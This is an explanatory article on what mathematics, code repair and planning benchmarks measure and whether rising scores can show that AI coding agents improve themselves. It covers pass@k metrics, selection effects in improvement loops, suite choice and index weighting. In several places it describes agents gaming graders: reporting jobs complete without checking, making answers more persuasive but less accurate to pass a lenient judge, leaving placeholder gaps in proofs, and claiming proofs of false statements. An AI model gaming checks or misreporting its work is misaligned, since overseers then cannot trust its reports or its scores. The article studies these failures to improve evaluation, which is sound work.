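# Benchmarks for AI coding agents: what mathematics, code repair and planning suites measure, and whether they can track self-improvement

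## What a benchmark score is, and what a claim of self-improvement needs from it

A benchmark, also called a suite, is a set of tasks and a rule for judging the results, used to compare AI systems. An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, checks the result and continues until it stops or runs out of time. The suites most often used to test coding agents contain mathematics problems, bugs from real software projects, or planning puzzles. The main result is usually one number, the share of attempts that succeed.

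Some agents can now rewrite their own code or retrain their own model, and their developers cite rising benchmark scores as evidence that the agents are improving themselves. That is a much stronger claim than "this agent solves 45% of these tasks", and it needs much more evidence.

Researchers use benchmark scores to choose between methods, and a reported gain of 3% can be enough to justify adopting a new model or pursuing a line of research, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Buyers read the scores too, and the US standards agency NIST counts procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Developers test their models before making safety decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, tracks AI self-improvement as one of three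 areas of dangerous capability, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of three new models reached the "High" threshold in that area.

### From one attempt to a pass rate

In a code repair task, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a description of a bug. It reads and edits files, runs commands and eventually stops. A grader then decides whether the attempt passes. For code repair, the grader is normally a set of hidden tests that the repaired program has to pass. For mathematics it is often an answer key, and for planning it is often a program that checks the plan step by step. Open-ended work may need a human or a second language model with a marking scheme. A good grader usually checks the result of the agent's work and ignores what the agent claims about it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an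 agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

The agent has two parts. The base model is the trained language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The harness, or scaffold, is the ordinary code around it. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time *t* as a pair, (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A score measures the model and harness together. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one base model, Devstral-2, on the same 500 repair tasks under two harnesses, and it solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other.

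Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. For this reason careful evaluators run each task several times. Say the agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *s* of them pass. There are at least three sensible ways to score that task, and the score for the whole suite is the average over its tasks:

$$\text{pass@1}:\; s/n,\qquad \text{pass@}k:\; 1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k:\; \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

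Pass@1 is the mean success rate over repeated attempts, and estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@*k* estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* the chance that all *k* do. The bracketed symbols count the ways of choosing *k* attempts from a larger number. If an agent makes four attempts at a task and two pass, the task contributes 1/2 to pass@1. Five of the six possible pairs of attempts include at least one success, so the task contributes 5/6 to pass@2. One pair contains two successes, so the task contributes 1/6 to pass^2.

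The same agent can get very different scores on the same tasks, all of them correct, depending on which metric is used. The pass@*k* formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), whose model solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% when one correct sample out of 100 was enough. But a user without the hidden tests generally doesn't know which of the 100 samples is correct. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% on the same tasks.

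### The self-improvement loop

Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a lasting change to the weights or the harness that an agent brings about by using signals from its own runs. Notes that the agent makes while working on a task and loses at the end of it don't count. Most systems that fit the definition go round a loop of roughly this kind:

1. Run the agent on a set of tasks and record what it did and how the grader judged it.
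2. Read the failures and look for a cause.
3. Propose a change to the agent.
4. Test the changed agent.
5. Keep the change or discard it, and begin again from whichever version survives.

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) give an example in *RSIGym*, their environment for such experiments. A strong language model read the logs of an existing agent and found that its harness stopped working when an output got cut off, treated a job as complete whenever the agent reported that it was, and shut down background services that the task still needed. The model rewrote the control code to fix these faults. The agent's mean score on 89 tasks in a computer terminal rose from 30.3% to 40.8%, with no change to the base model's weights.

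The change here was to the harness. A loop can also change the training data, or training settings such as the learning rate, and retrain the base model, which changes its weights. Harness changes are quick and easy to undo. Retraining costs more and alters the model's behaviour everywhere, including on tasks nobody was thinking of.

Researchers often use the "self" in "self-improvement" loosely. In the run just described, one model improved an agent built on another. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) likewise have one model write the changes while a cheaper one attempts the tasks. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 58% of them, the improvement loop changed part of the system running it. In 28% it changed a component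 that the system went on to use, and in 14% it improved something separate.

### The argument from a higher score to self-improvement

Suppose such a loop has run and the score has gone up. It is tempting to conclude at once that the agent has improved itself, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the rise alone. The full argument needs something like the following premises:

1. The tasks call on the skill named.
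2. The grader is right, and the answers were not already known.
3. The two scores lie on the same scale.
4. The difference exceeds what chance and selection produce.
5. The gain holds on tasks the agent did not practise on, and came from its own change.

Therefore, the agent has improved itself in that skill.

The conclusion leaves open whether the agent has also become better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat that as a separate claim, to be tested by running the earlier and later improvement procedures on the same starting system with the same budget and comparing what they produce.

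Each premise can fail on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. An agent attempts 50 code repair tasks twice each. At the start, 30 of its 100 attempts pass. After some time in the loop, 45 pass, so its pass@1 has risen from 30% to 45%. Its developer announces that the agent has taught itself to debug.

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves. Suppose, though, that every bug description in this suite identifies the faulty line and gives its replacement, and that the old agent failed mostly because the software could not apply edits in the format it produced. If the loop fixed the format, the grades would be right and the gain would be solid and appear on any new task of the same sort, but it would not be a gain in debugging.

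Real cases are harder to judge. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, the best score on competition mathematics rose from 31.67% to 97.78%. The harnesses that agents submitted for that suite combine several sampled answers into one, which makes an agent more dependable without teaching the base model any mathematics. Whether that is an improvement in mathematical reasoning depends on whether the claim is about the agent or the model inside it. Training also changed in these runs, so the final score doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of combining answers.

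Testing an agent on new tasks is valuable, but it does not catch score gains that come from a defect the new tasks share. Suppose the tasks do require debugging, but some ask for a script without giving a file name, while the hidden tests look for one particular name. Anthropic mentions that an audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, found this fault with file paths. An agent that learns the customary names will pass tasks it could already solve. Or suppose the bugs come from public projects, the base model saw the fixes during training, and a new prompt that mentions the project's version number leads the model to recall the fix. In either case, fresh tasks from the same source would show the same gain.

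**The scale.** Now suppose the agent's change is a real improvement, worth five points on these tasks and on others. The other ten points come from the developer's move, between the two tests, to machines with more memory and a longer time limit. The agent did improve, but by a third of what the scores suggest. This is plausible, since Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points on the second version of Terminal-Bench between the most and least generous machine set-ups it tried. A switch from pass@1 to pass@5 would distort the comparison even more. It would have raised the score of Bjarnason and colleagues' agent by 18.5 points with no change to the agent.

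**Chance and selection.** If every attempt has an independent 30% chance of passing, the score over 100 attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 points. Chance would rarely raise the score of a single run by 15 points, but a self-improvement loop tries many changes and keeps whatever scores best. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that when all the changes are useless, the loop still accepts some of them, and the expected rise is the standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of versions tested. For the original agent and 99 useless variants, that maximum is 2.51. The loop would accept 4.2 changes on average and show a gain of about 11.5 points, so a rise of 15 would not be unusual.

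The calculation is only a reference point, because it assumes that errors are independent, and tasks that an agent always passes or always fails would shrink the noise. But it shows that this premise can fail even when the others hold. One of the invented agent's changes may be worth four points on any repair task, but the rise from 30% to 45% is not good evidence of that, because a loop of useless changes could well have produced it.

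Fu and colleagues began with an agent that passed 14 of 50 terminal tasks, and their search found a version that passed 19. When they ran both three times on the full set of 89 tasks, the starting agent averaged 29.2% and the new version 28.1%. Another version from the same search, which had passed 18 of the 50 and which a language model preferred after reading its code, averaged 36.7%. The search had therefore found a real improvement, but picking the agent with the highest score on the 50 tasks would have missed it.

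**New tasks and the agent's own change.** Finally, suppose the 50 tasks come from a dozen software projects, and the agent has written itself notes on how to build and test each project. It scores 45% every time the developer repeats the test, but drops back to 30% on tasks from other projects. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A self-improvement loop works directly on benchmark accuracy, while the claim of self-improvement is about generalized accuracy.

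Meng and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B, when set to improve itself, selected a retrained version that raised its mean score on six office and science tasks from 0.58 to 0.75. On all 37 tasks in the set, the retrained version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. With only six tasks, luck may have contributed as much to the gain as narrow practice did.

Even a gain that holds everywhere may not be the agent's doing. For example, the company that supplies the base model may have quietly replaced it with a better one between the two tests. Rerunning the old version under the new conditions controls for this. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a suite in which agents rewrite machine-learning algorithms, does this by running the original code and the agent's version on the same hardware, with the same time budget and evaluator, so that only the source code differs.

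Many studies lack some of this evidence. Of the 90 that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes. Only 22% ran the whole improvement loop at least twice and tested the outcomes outside the development tasks, both of which are needed to tell a reliable procedure from a single lucky run. These figures rely largely on a language model's classification of the studies and are probably too high. In a random sample that human readers checked, the shares were 45% and 14%.

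## How suites are chosen: cheap checking, cost, coverage and room to improve

The tasks chosen for testing a coding agent, or for a loop that improves one, limit what the scores can measure. If an agent only attempts bug fixes, its scores don't show whether it can design a program.

People who choose suites generally want tasks that a program can grade, runs that are cheap and quick, and enough headroom (the gap between the present score and the highest attainable one) for an improvement to show. They also want tasks that anyone can download, scores they can compare with those in earlier papers, and coverage of different kinds of work. These goals conflict, and no suite meets all of them.

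### Cheap grading, expensive runs

A self-improvement loop has to grade every attempt by every version of the agent, so grading time matters more there than in an ordinary test. *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes an index in which each agent makes three attempts at each of 322 tasks, or 966 attempts in all. If a person needed ten minutes to grade each attempt, grading one agent would take 161 hours, and grading 100 versions would take about eight years of full-time work.

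Mathematics, code repair and planning appear often in this research largely because answer keys, hidden tests and plan validators can check the answers without a person. The tests for a real bug often exist already, because the developers added them when they fixed it. Somebody does the hard thinking once, when making the task, and checking each answer after that takes little effort.

The attempts themselves can still be expensive. In version 5 of its broader Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the ten leading models it compared cost between $0.96 and $13.04 a task. At $10 an attempt, 966 attempts cost $9,660, and a loop that tested 100 versions would cost $966,000. This is a good reason to search on a small sample, as Fu and colleagues did with their 50 terminal tasks, although luck affects the results more when the sample is small. Lowering the model's effort also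 saves money, but it changes what the test measures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much.

### Where the criteria conflict

In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested MetaRSI-v1, their self-improvement system, on a small open model with four suites: terminal tasks, code repair, science questions and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When they moved to six of the strongest models, they kept only the terminal tasks. They dropped AIME because it was saturated, with scores too near the ceiling to separate the models. The science questions allowed changes only to the prompt, so they would hardly have tested an agent. Scores on the repair suite, SWE-bench Pro, depended too heavily on the harness. The best published result was 59.1%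 on a leaderboard that runs every model in one harness, and about 80% in harnesses that developers chose.

Even the terminal suite may soon stop being useful for this purpose, because the six models' average score rose from 80.0% before the loop to 91.3% after three rounds.

Replacing a saturated suite restores room to improve but breaks the comparison with earlier results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, it said it had delayed updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now also lists MATH-500, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a suite of programming problems, as retired. Removing easy tasks from a suite also makes room to improve. For version 5, the company used 40 of the 70 physics questions in the CritPt suite,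 leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining questions were therefore selected for being hard for those seven models in particular.

Public tasks let anyone repeat a result, but their answers can leak into training data. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index based on private tasks or hidden answers from 20% to 40% in version 4.2 and to 60% in version 5, to make the scores harder to game. The drawback is that outsiders can't inspect the hidden material. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) left FrontierCode, a private coding suite, out of its analysis of task attributes because the researchers couldn't get the data.

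Realistic tasks are scarce. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a suite of ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, built from private production code that the company licensed from businesses. Each of eight agents had eight scored attempts at each task, or 640 in total, which removes much of the luck from the scores on those tasks. But each task still accounts for ten points of the score, and more attempts can't show how the agents would do on other tasks.

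People also disagree about what good coverage means. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise suites that pick fields by their share of the economy. They want the fields where the strongest models will matter most, so their suite includes chip design and leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the strongest models, but it relies on a forecast of where those models will be useful. The suite also spreads its 206 tasks over eleven fields, or about 19 for each.

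### A census of self-improving systems

Tan and colleagues also counted which kinds of feedback self-improving systems use. They drew candidates from three surveys and three community lists, covering papers from 2022 to August 2026. To be included, a system had to learn from its own runs, change its own data, harness or weights, and start the next round from the changed version. Its paper also had to report a numerical result on a named benchmark, and 45 systems met all these criteria.

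For each system, Tan and colleagues recorded the target used to judge changes. In 31 of the 45 systems (69%), a machine can check this target against a fixed standard. Fourteen of these systems used tests or other checks of running code, 16 used answer keys or multiple-choice labels, and one used a computed objective. Of the other 14 systems, ten used a reward from a game or simulator, three used expert or domain review, and one used a language model as judge. Programs also compute the game and simulator rewards, so 41 of the 45 systems (91%) have automatic feedback.

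The researchers then sorted 22 domains into five levels by how people check practical work in each. There are 55 loops because some systems count in more than one domain.

| Level | How the work is checked | Domains | Examples | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or matching an exact answer | 9 | software engineering, competition mathematics | 41 |
| 2 | Simulation or numerical calculation | 2 | simulated environments, engineering design | 10 |
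| 3 | Reproducing a reported result | 2 | machine-learning research, single-cell genomics | 2 |
| 4 | Carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument | 3 | robotics, materials science | 1 |
| 5 | Expert judgement without a known right answer | 6 | law, history, economics | 1 |

So 53 of the 55 loops sit on the three easiest levels. Even the one in law sorts cases by criminal charge, a narrow task with a definite answer. Each loop takes the level of its domain, so a coding system scored by a rubric still counts as level 1. Simulators are at level 2 here but fall outside the 69%, so the two headline figures measure slightly different things.

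An obvious alternative explanation is that researchers build loops where models are already good. Tan and colleagues tested this on the 17 domains for which they had a capability score, the best published result on a chosen benchmark. The number of loops does rise with capability, with a correlation of 0.64. But models tend to be good at the things that are easy to check, so the two explanations overlap. A partial correlation separates them by asking how closely two quantities move together once a third is held fixed. With *N* for the number of loops, *R* for the level and *C* for capability, it is

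$$r_{NR\cdot C}=\frac{r_{NR}-r_{NC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

In these 17 domains, $r_{NR}$ is −0.77, $r_{NC}$ is 0.64 and $r_{RC}$ is −0.51, which gives a partial correlation of −0.67. Among domains of equal capability, those that are harder to check tend to have fewer loops (p = 0.005). Swapping *R* and *C* gives a partial correlation of 0.45 between capability and the number of loops with *R* held fixed, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

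Tan and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that verification, not capability, determines where self-improvement can happen. With only 17 domains, the rough 95% interval for the strength of the link with self-improvement is 0.26 to 0.87 for verification and −0.06 to 0.77 for capability, so capability could matter nearly as much. The capability scores also come from models of different ages. Those for history and economics are from GPT-4o, released in 2024, while several others are from models released in 2026. Cause may also run the other way, because a domain with a convenient test attracts training effort, and models then become good at it.

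The inclusion rule is a bigger limitation, because a system had to have a numerical result on a named benchmark, and such benchmarks are more common where checking is easy. The census would miss a law firm's agent that improves through partners' comments, as well as an AI company's unpublished loop. It is good evidence of where published, benchmarked loops are, but not that loops elsewhere are absent or would fail.

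### What model developers report

Developers releasing a new model face a similar choice. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues reviewed the reports on three leading models and found nine coding suites in them.

| Suite | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | yes | yes | yes |
| Terminal-Bench | yes | yes | yes |
| FrontierCode | yes | yes | no |
| FrontierSWE | no | yes | yes |
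| SWE-Atlas-QnA | yes | no | no |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | no | yes | no |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | no | yes | no |
| SWE-bench Pro | no | yes | no |
| Vibe Code Bench | no | no | yes |

Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports, and five of the nine suites appear in just one. The suites were clearly chosen for automatic grading, since all nine use tests, other programmatic checks or a language model as judge. They were also clearly chosen for room to improve. Berndt and colleagues date seven of the nine to 2026, and the reports omit SWE-bench Verified, an older repair suite on which the best score had reached 97.0% by August.

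The list doesn't show why each developer chose the suites it did. A company that tried ten suites and published its four best results would leave the same record as one that tried only four.

Suite makers compete on the same criteria. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advertises that its suite has 81% fewer grading errors than other leading suites and that maintainers of software projects selected its tasks by hand. The error figure comes from Cognition's analysis of its own product.

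### Turning several suites into one number

An index combines scores from several suites into one number, so its makers must decide how much each suite counts. Version 2.1 of the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, from November 2026, combines FrontierCode (132 tasks in real software projects), Terminal-Bench (66 command-line tasks) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (124 questions about how a codebase works). Artificial Analysis averages the three attempts at each task, then averages across the tasks in each suite, and gives the three suites equal weight.

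Weighting the suites equally gives more weight to each task in a smaller suite. Terminal-Bench has half as many tasks as FrontierCode, so each of its tasks moves the index twice as far. The suites also score attempts differently. An attempt on FrontierCode scores zero if it fails any essential check and between 70% and 100% if it passes them all, while the other two suites record only a pass or a fail. An agent that succeeds on half the tasks would score 50 on Terminal-Bench and between 35 and 50 on FrontierCode. Cognition publishes both a rubric score and a pass rate for FrontierCode, so anyone building the index must choose between them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a results page from a research group that tracks AI progress, shows only the rubric score.

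The weights can decide which agent ranks first. For example, of two hypothetical agents, agent A might be better at changing software projects and agent B better in the terminal, while both score the same on questions about code.

| | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas-QnA | Equal weights | 60/40/0 | By number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 48.2 |
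| Agent B | 40 | 73 | 40 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 46.8 |

With equal weights, B leads by a point. The 60/40/0 column follows the coding part of the company's Intelligence Index, where FrontierCode counts for 15% of the total, Terminal-Bench for 10% and SWE-Atlas-QnA for 0%. A leads with those weights, and also if every task counts the same. A scores 10 points higher on FrontierCode and B scores 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench, so A leads overall whenever FrontierCode has more than 1.3 times the weight of Terminal-Bench. None of these weightings is wrong, but a developer who chose among them after seeing the scores could name either agent as the winner.

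Real rankings change in the same way with the choice of suites. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* advises reading the company's index alongside the scores on each suite, because agents with similar totals can have different strengths. Their costs can also be very different. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on an earlier version of the coding index at less than half the cost per task.

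The weights also help determine what a self-improving agent becomes if its loop keeps whatever raises the index. A change that gains four points on Terminal-Bench and loses three on FrontierCode would be kept under equal weights but rejected under a 60/40 split that favors FrontierCode.

### Checkable work and important work

A fair objection is that choosing suites this way favours what a machine can check over what matters. Berndt and colleagues point out that passing tests on finished code doesn't show that an agent can understand requirements, design a system or review someone else's work. The census by Tan and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond code. They found only one loop across economics, health, law, history and philosophy, even though the best published scores they used for those domains lie between 67.8% and 80.8%.

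Tan and colleagues add that scores fall by 35 to 83 points between exam-like benchmarks and benchmarks of practical work in the same field. This supports the objection less than it seems to. In software engineering, the 38-point gap is between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which are both graded by running tests. The gap comes from harder tasks and different models and harnesses, not from whether a machine can check the work.

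The best reply to the objection is that a loop can't separate gains from losses without a reliable check. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat feedback on a changed agent as the evidence for keeping or discarding it, so a loop with bad feedback will keep bad changes.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks will score 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46%. A change then makes its answers more persuasive but slightly less accurate. The agent now solves only 35% of its tasks, but the judge passes 45% of its wrong answers, so the score rises to about 54% and the loop keeps the change. Adding more tasks with the same judge won't reveal the mistake. Tan and colleagues argue that, from inside a loop, a better agent and an easier definition of success produce the same number, so they want the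 grader and the final test to be out of the agent's reach.

But this reply supports using reliable checks, which don't have to be cheap. A laboratory instrument can be slow but trustworthy, and a panel of experts may be accurate enough to detect a large improvement. Tan and colleagues suggest building more checkers, and FrontierCode is an attempt at one. It uses tests, a rubric and a language model to estimate whether a maintainer would accept a change, which people used to judge. Showing that its estimates agree with maintainers' decisions requires separate evidence.

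A developer can also run the self-improvement loop on tasks that are quick to grade and save slower grading for the end, when only the original and final agents need comparing. If each attempt took ten minutes to grade, people could grade both agents on 100 realistic tasks in about 33 hours.

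## Mathematics suites and the skills they measure

Answer keys make many mathematics problems easy to grade, but mathematicians mostly write proofs, which an answer key can't check. Mathematics suites therefore come in three formats.

| Format | What the solver submits | What grades it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A number or expression | A program or language model that compares it with a key | GSM8K, MATH, AIME, FrontierMath |
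| Written proof | A full argument in words and symbols | People or language models with a marking scheme | Olympiad papers |
| Formal proof | Code in Lean, a language for writing proofs | The Lean checker, step by step | miniF2F, PutnamBench |

GSM8K is the easiest of the final-answer suites. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) describes GSM8K's 1,319 test questions as grade-school problems that need only the four basic operations. The difficulty is in working out from a story what to add, what to multiply and in what order. MATH uses problems from high-school competitions, which also require algebra over several steps. AIME problems usually need a non-routine idea as well, such as a clever substitution or an unexpected way of counting. FrontierMath's problems, which come from expert mathematicians, need such ideas at the level of research.

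A written proof also tests whether the solver can write an argument that covers every case and justifies every claim. A formal proof further tests whether the solver can formalize mathematics, which means writing it in Lean's exact syntax and finding the library results that each step relies on.

### A right answer from a wrong argument

This problem is in the style of the AIME, though much easier. Two positive whole numbers add up to 20. What is the largest possible value of their product?

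Suppose a problem asks for the largest product of two numbers that add up to 20. A solver might argue that the two numbers are interchangeable, so the product must be largest when they are equal, which gives 10 × 10 = 100. This answer would get full marks against an answer key, but the argument is wrong. By the same reasoning, the largest possible sum of their squares would be 10² + 10² = 200, but 19² + 1² is 362. To prove the answer properly, the solver could write the numbers as 10 + *d* and 10 − *d*. Their product is 100 − *d*², which is at most 100 and equals 100 when *d* is zero.

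A careful marker would reject the first argument and accept the second. Lean would also reject the first, because there is no theorem that a symmetric problem has its maximum where the variables are equal.

However, the formal version may not fully capture the original problem. Someone might state the problem in Lean as "for all natural numbers *x* and *y*, if *x* + *y* = 20 then *xy* ≤ 100". This gives away the answer, so the solver only has to prove it. It also leaves out half the problem, since nothing requires the product to reach 100, and a bound of 1,000 could also be proved. Lean can guarantee that a proof matches the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the problem. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, do this by hand for ArXivLean, a suite of theorems from recent research papers. It is one of several suites on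 MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics.

Lean also lets a user leave a gap in a proof and mark it with a placeholder. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite themselves as they work on a changing set of tasks. The researchers reject proofs with placeholders and recheck every proof in a process the agents cannot access.

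### Marking written proofs

When *MathArena* (2025) introduced the platform, people marked all the proofs because automatic marking at scale was still an open problem. Dekoninck and colleagues then tried three language models as judges on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a six-problem proof competition, and reviewed the marks themselves. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% after human review. Opus 4.6 had given its own proofs 58.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had given them 66.1% and GPT-5.4 had given them 47.0%.

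Most of the errors were too generous, so the researchers used the lowest of the three marks. If the three were far apart, they ran a second round of judging first. Opus 4.6 scored 46.4% by this method, very close to the result from human marking. The human reviewers could read the judges' explanations as they worked, which makes the agreement less impressive. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had together found every fault.

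Dekoninck and colleagues avoid this problem in another suite, BrokenArXiv, by asking models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to classify the response. A model gets three points for identifying the statement as false, two for stating that it has no proof, one for proving a different statement without disclosing the change and none for claiming success. A model that always stated that it had no proof would score 66.7%. In October 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol scored 80.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 39.8%, although Argon answered 83.0% of that month's final-answer questions correctly. A high score on final-answer questions therefore doesn't show that an agent can recognize when it has no proof.

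### GSM-Symbolic and the models that came after it

GSM-Symbolic was an early and influential study of what high scores on word problems mean. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The drops varied widely. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%.

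The researchers also made questions harder by adding clauses. In one example, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Two more clauses lower the rate to 30 cents after 25 minutes and take 25% off any bill over $10, so the same call costs $18. On questions with two added clauses, GPT-4o scored 88.0% and Gemma2-9B scored 41.8%.

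Another set, GSM-NoOp, added clauses that were meant to have no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% on this set, and that of Phi-3-mini, a small model, to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

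Later work weakened that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and when the researchers allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

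The other models may still have been affected, since a comparison based on 100 original questions can easily miss a small drop. It is also suggestive that so many models' scores fell. But the models all answered the same questions, so either larger numbers in the new versions or memorization of the originals could have lowered most of the scores together. GSM1K, a new set of questions written to resemble GSM8K, was designed to detect such memorization.

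The other challenge concerns the irrelevant clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't release their set of questions with such clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used a language model to write a new one. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all lost accuracy on it, much as earlier models had on the original. A second language model then checked whether each added clause was truly irrelevant, and it kept only 117 of the 945 questions. On those, the three models' scores fell by zero to two points, which could be due to chance.

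GPT-4o had also taken part in the original study, so its recovery must be due to the change in questions, not progress in AI. A reader told that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why the question mentions their size. The filter may have been too strict, though, keeping only the clauses that are easiest to ignore. A second checker kept 36% of the questions instead of 12% and often disagreed with the first, but the drops disappeared with either selection.

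Other tests of altered problems gave mixed results in 2025. *MathRobust-LV* reworded high-school problems without changing their content, and found that smaller models' scores fell 9 to 11% while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were fairly stable. *Recitation over Reasoning* changed a phrase so that the familiar solution no longer applied, and reported losses of up to 60% for o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The second kind of change is a better test of whether a model is repeating a known solution, but o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are now old. GSM-Symbolic is weak evidence that current models do not reason, and a high score on it is weak evidence of any skill beyond careful grade-school arithmetic.

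### Which suites still separate models

The AIME has two papers of 15 problems each, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 papers, or about 29 problems, so a better model could solve only about one more. Small differences between lower scores aren't very informative either, because an agent with an independent 90% chance of solving each problem has a standard deviation of 5.5 points in its score on a single attempt at all 30.

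Scores on harder suites have also quickly approached the maximum. The best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just under 5% on that exam, and a year later GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the next one. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name.

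New research problems still leave AI systems some room for improvement. First Proof (2026) gives them sets of ten research problems in the style of unpublished ones, and in October thirty experts marked the proofs.

Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. ProofCouncil, a harness built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven in the June round, which used different problems.

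| Suite | Format | Best score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Final answer | 97% | GPT-5.5 | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Final answer | 98% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| ArXivMath, October 2026 | Final answer | 90.4% | GPT-6.1 Sol | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| USAMO 2026 | Written proof | 98% | GPT-5.5 | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| First Proof, October 2026 | Written proof | 9 of 10 | ProofCouncil | First Proof |
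| miniF2F | Formal proof | 99.2% | Goedel-Architect | Li and colleagues |
| ArXivLean, September 2026 | Formal proof | 47.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Dekoninck and colleagues |

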